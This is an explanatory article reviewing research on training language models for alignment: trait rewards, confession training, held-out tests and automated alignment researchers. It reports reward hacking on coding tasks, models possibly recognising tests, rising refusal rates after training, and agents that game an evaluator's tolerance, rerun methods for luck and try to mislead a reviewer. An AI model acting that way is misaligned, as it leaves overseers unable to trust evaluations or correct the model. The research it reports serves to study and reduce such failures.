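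The designers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations by combining each trait with one of twelve subject areas, such as law or engineering. Each conversation had its own scoring criteria. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial that the model cited earlier is real. To score well, the model must withdraw the claim, invent no new citations and separate strong evidence from weak. The designers chose situations in which neither a blanket refusal nor ordinary helpfulness would score well.

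The comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the ordinary mixture. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that the training did not use, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The tests covered subjects including deception, reward hacking, safety and health advice.

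A control run makes it unlikely that the new conversations alone caused the improvement. The researchers trained another model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven. Because only the reward differed, this is close to the comparison that most before-and-after studies of self-training lack.

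The model also improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health when the added data covered only health. On programming tasks that a model cannot complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The mixture therefore does not need a safety reward for every kind of task, although 0.400 is still far too low for a reliable safeguard.

More frequent refusals explain part of the gain. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases in which both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals don't explain the whole gain. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 9.1-point gain they explain, because it leaves out every case in which the model began refusing after training.

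The gain was smaller on more realistic inputs. It averaged 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used data from real use of OpenAI's products, so it must have averaged about 11.5 on the other 37. The tests based on real use may have left less room for improvement, or the model may have behaved better when a prompt resembled a test. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out some effect of the model recognising tests.

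Task performance rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA and from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. The improvement is surprising because it came with less training on ordinary tasks, and the paper does not explain it. The published error bars measure variation between test samples, not between training runs, so part of the improvement could be due to chance differences between the two runs.

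The trained model was also harder to corrupt with prompts. When instructed to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average health score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. The trained model also resisted later fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than a model with no reinforcement learning. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the trait rewards, because any long reinforcement learning run might make behaviour harder to change.

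Anthropic relies more on a written statement of values and on teaching the model the reasons behind them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, nobody has directly compared the two approaches.

### A separate reward for confession

Trait rewards score the model's visible behavior, so they are less useful when the model has cheated in a way the grader did not notice. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this by asking the model for a second output, a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was meant to follow and reports whether it followed them and where it was unsure. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and its contents do not affect the reward for the original answer.

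The separation matters because, with a shared reward, a model could lose task reward by admitting that it cheated. Suppose cheating earns 1 on the task, a confession that the judge accepts as honest earns another 1, and the judge catches 60% of false denials, so a false denial earns 0.4 on average. If admitting the cheating cancelled the task reward, the model would earn 1 in total by confessing and 1.4 by denying. With separate rewards, it earns 2 by confessing and still earns 1.4 by denying.

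In OpenAI's tests, designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Confession training aims only to make misbehaviour visible, not to stop it. A model cannot confess a mistake it has not detected, so some hallucinations would go unreported. The judge also needs some independent evidence of what happened, or the model could learn to write plausible confessions instead of true ones.

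Penalising the behaviour that a confession reveals would join the two rewards again. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn more generally that penalising detected cheating can teach a model to hide it better. Developers can still use confessions to find and repair faulty environments, because that removes the reward for cheating without penalising the model for admitting it.

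### Measures kept out of training

The same problem gives developers a reason to keep some tests out of training. Anthropic found that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to one of its misalignment evaluations lowered the rate of misalignment on that evaluation. Scores on separate automated audits did not improve, so relying on the first evaluation alone would have misled the company into thinking the training had worked. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

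A reward-seeking model may recognise a new test and guess what it rewards, so keeping a test secret does not fully protect it. OpenAI reports that by the end of one capabilities-focused run, models sometimes reasoned about oversight so elaborately that researchers could not easily tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment test. Some models also wrongly decided that the test rewarded obeying dangerous instructions, so a bad score can be as hard to interpret as a good one.

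A held-out test also loses its independence if developers keep revising their training until a model passes it, and automated research makes this selection much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to correct each of ten faults in a small open model, including deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and read one another's results.

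The agents' objective combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean:

$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{n}\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{original}_b}{1-\text{original}_b}\right)^{1/n}.$$

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. One that closes half the gap on all three gets 50% on both measures. When the objective is the geometric mean, a large gain on one benchmark cannot make up for no gain on another, as it could in a weighted sum.

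The evaluator treated general ability as a constraint. It rejected a method if the model's score on general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following fell so far that its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of about 11 points. Scores for instruction following fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but if the comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The comparisons were not entirely independent, because some faults shared a starting model. The agents had probably found that the rule allowed such drops and taken advantage of it.

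Each fault also had a benchmark that the agents did not know about. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the original model on this benchmark. The separate test matters because an agent that tries about 150 methods will find some that score well by luck. If all 150 were equally good and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still appear about 5 points better than average. Gains from optimising a single benchmark did not generalise, so the varied objective and the separate test were both useful.

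The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer an independent test of those methods. They ran the final test with Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents new scenarios and talks to the model being tested over several turns. The chosen methods reduced the target behaviour for almost every fault and conversation length, and worked on larger models too. They also outperformed the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

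The agents sometimes cheated too. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, agents reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. Others involved attempts to mislead the reviewer or training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of the flagged methods became the reported method for any fault. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a more reward-seeking agent might be better at avoiding it.

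A smaller experiment came closer to the training of a deployed model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The best result was an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. In this experiment Sonnet 5 optimised Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. However, the evaluator rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests, which blocked two easy ways to raise the score.

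A method that works on held-out data may still fail in production. In an earlier study, Anthropic had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a stronger model on a weaker model's judgements, and tested their best methods on data the agents had not seen. The agents greatly outperformed human researchers on the original task. But The Decoder reports that the effect disappeared when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models.
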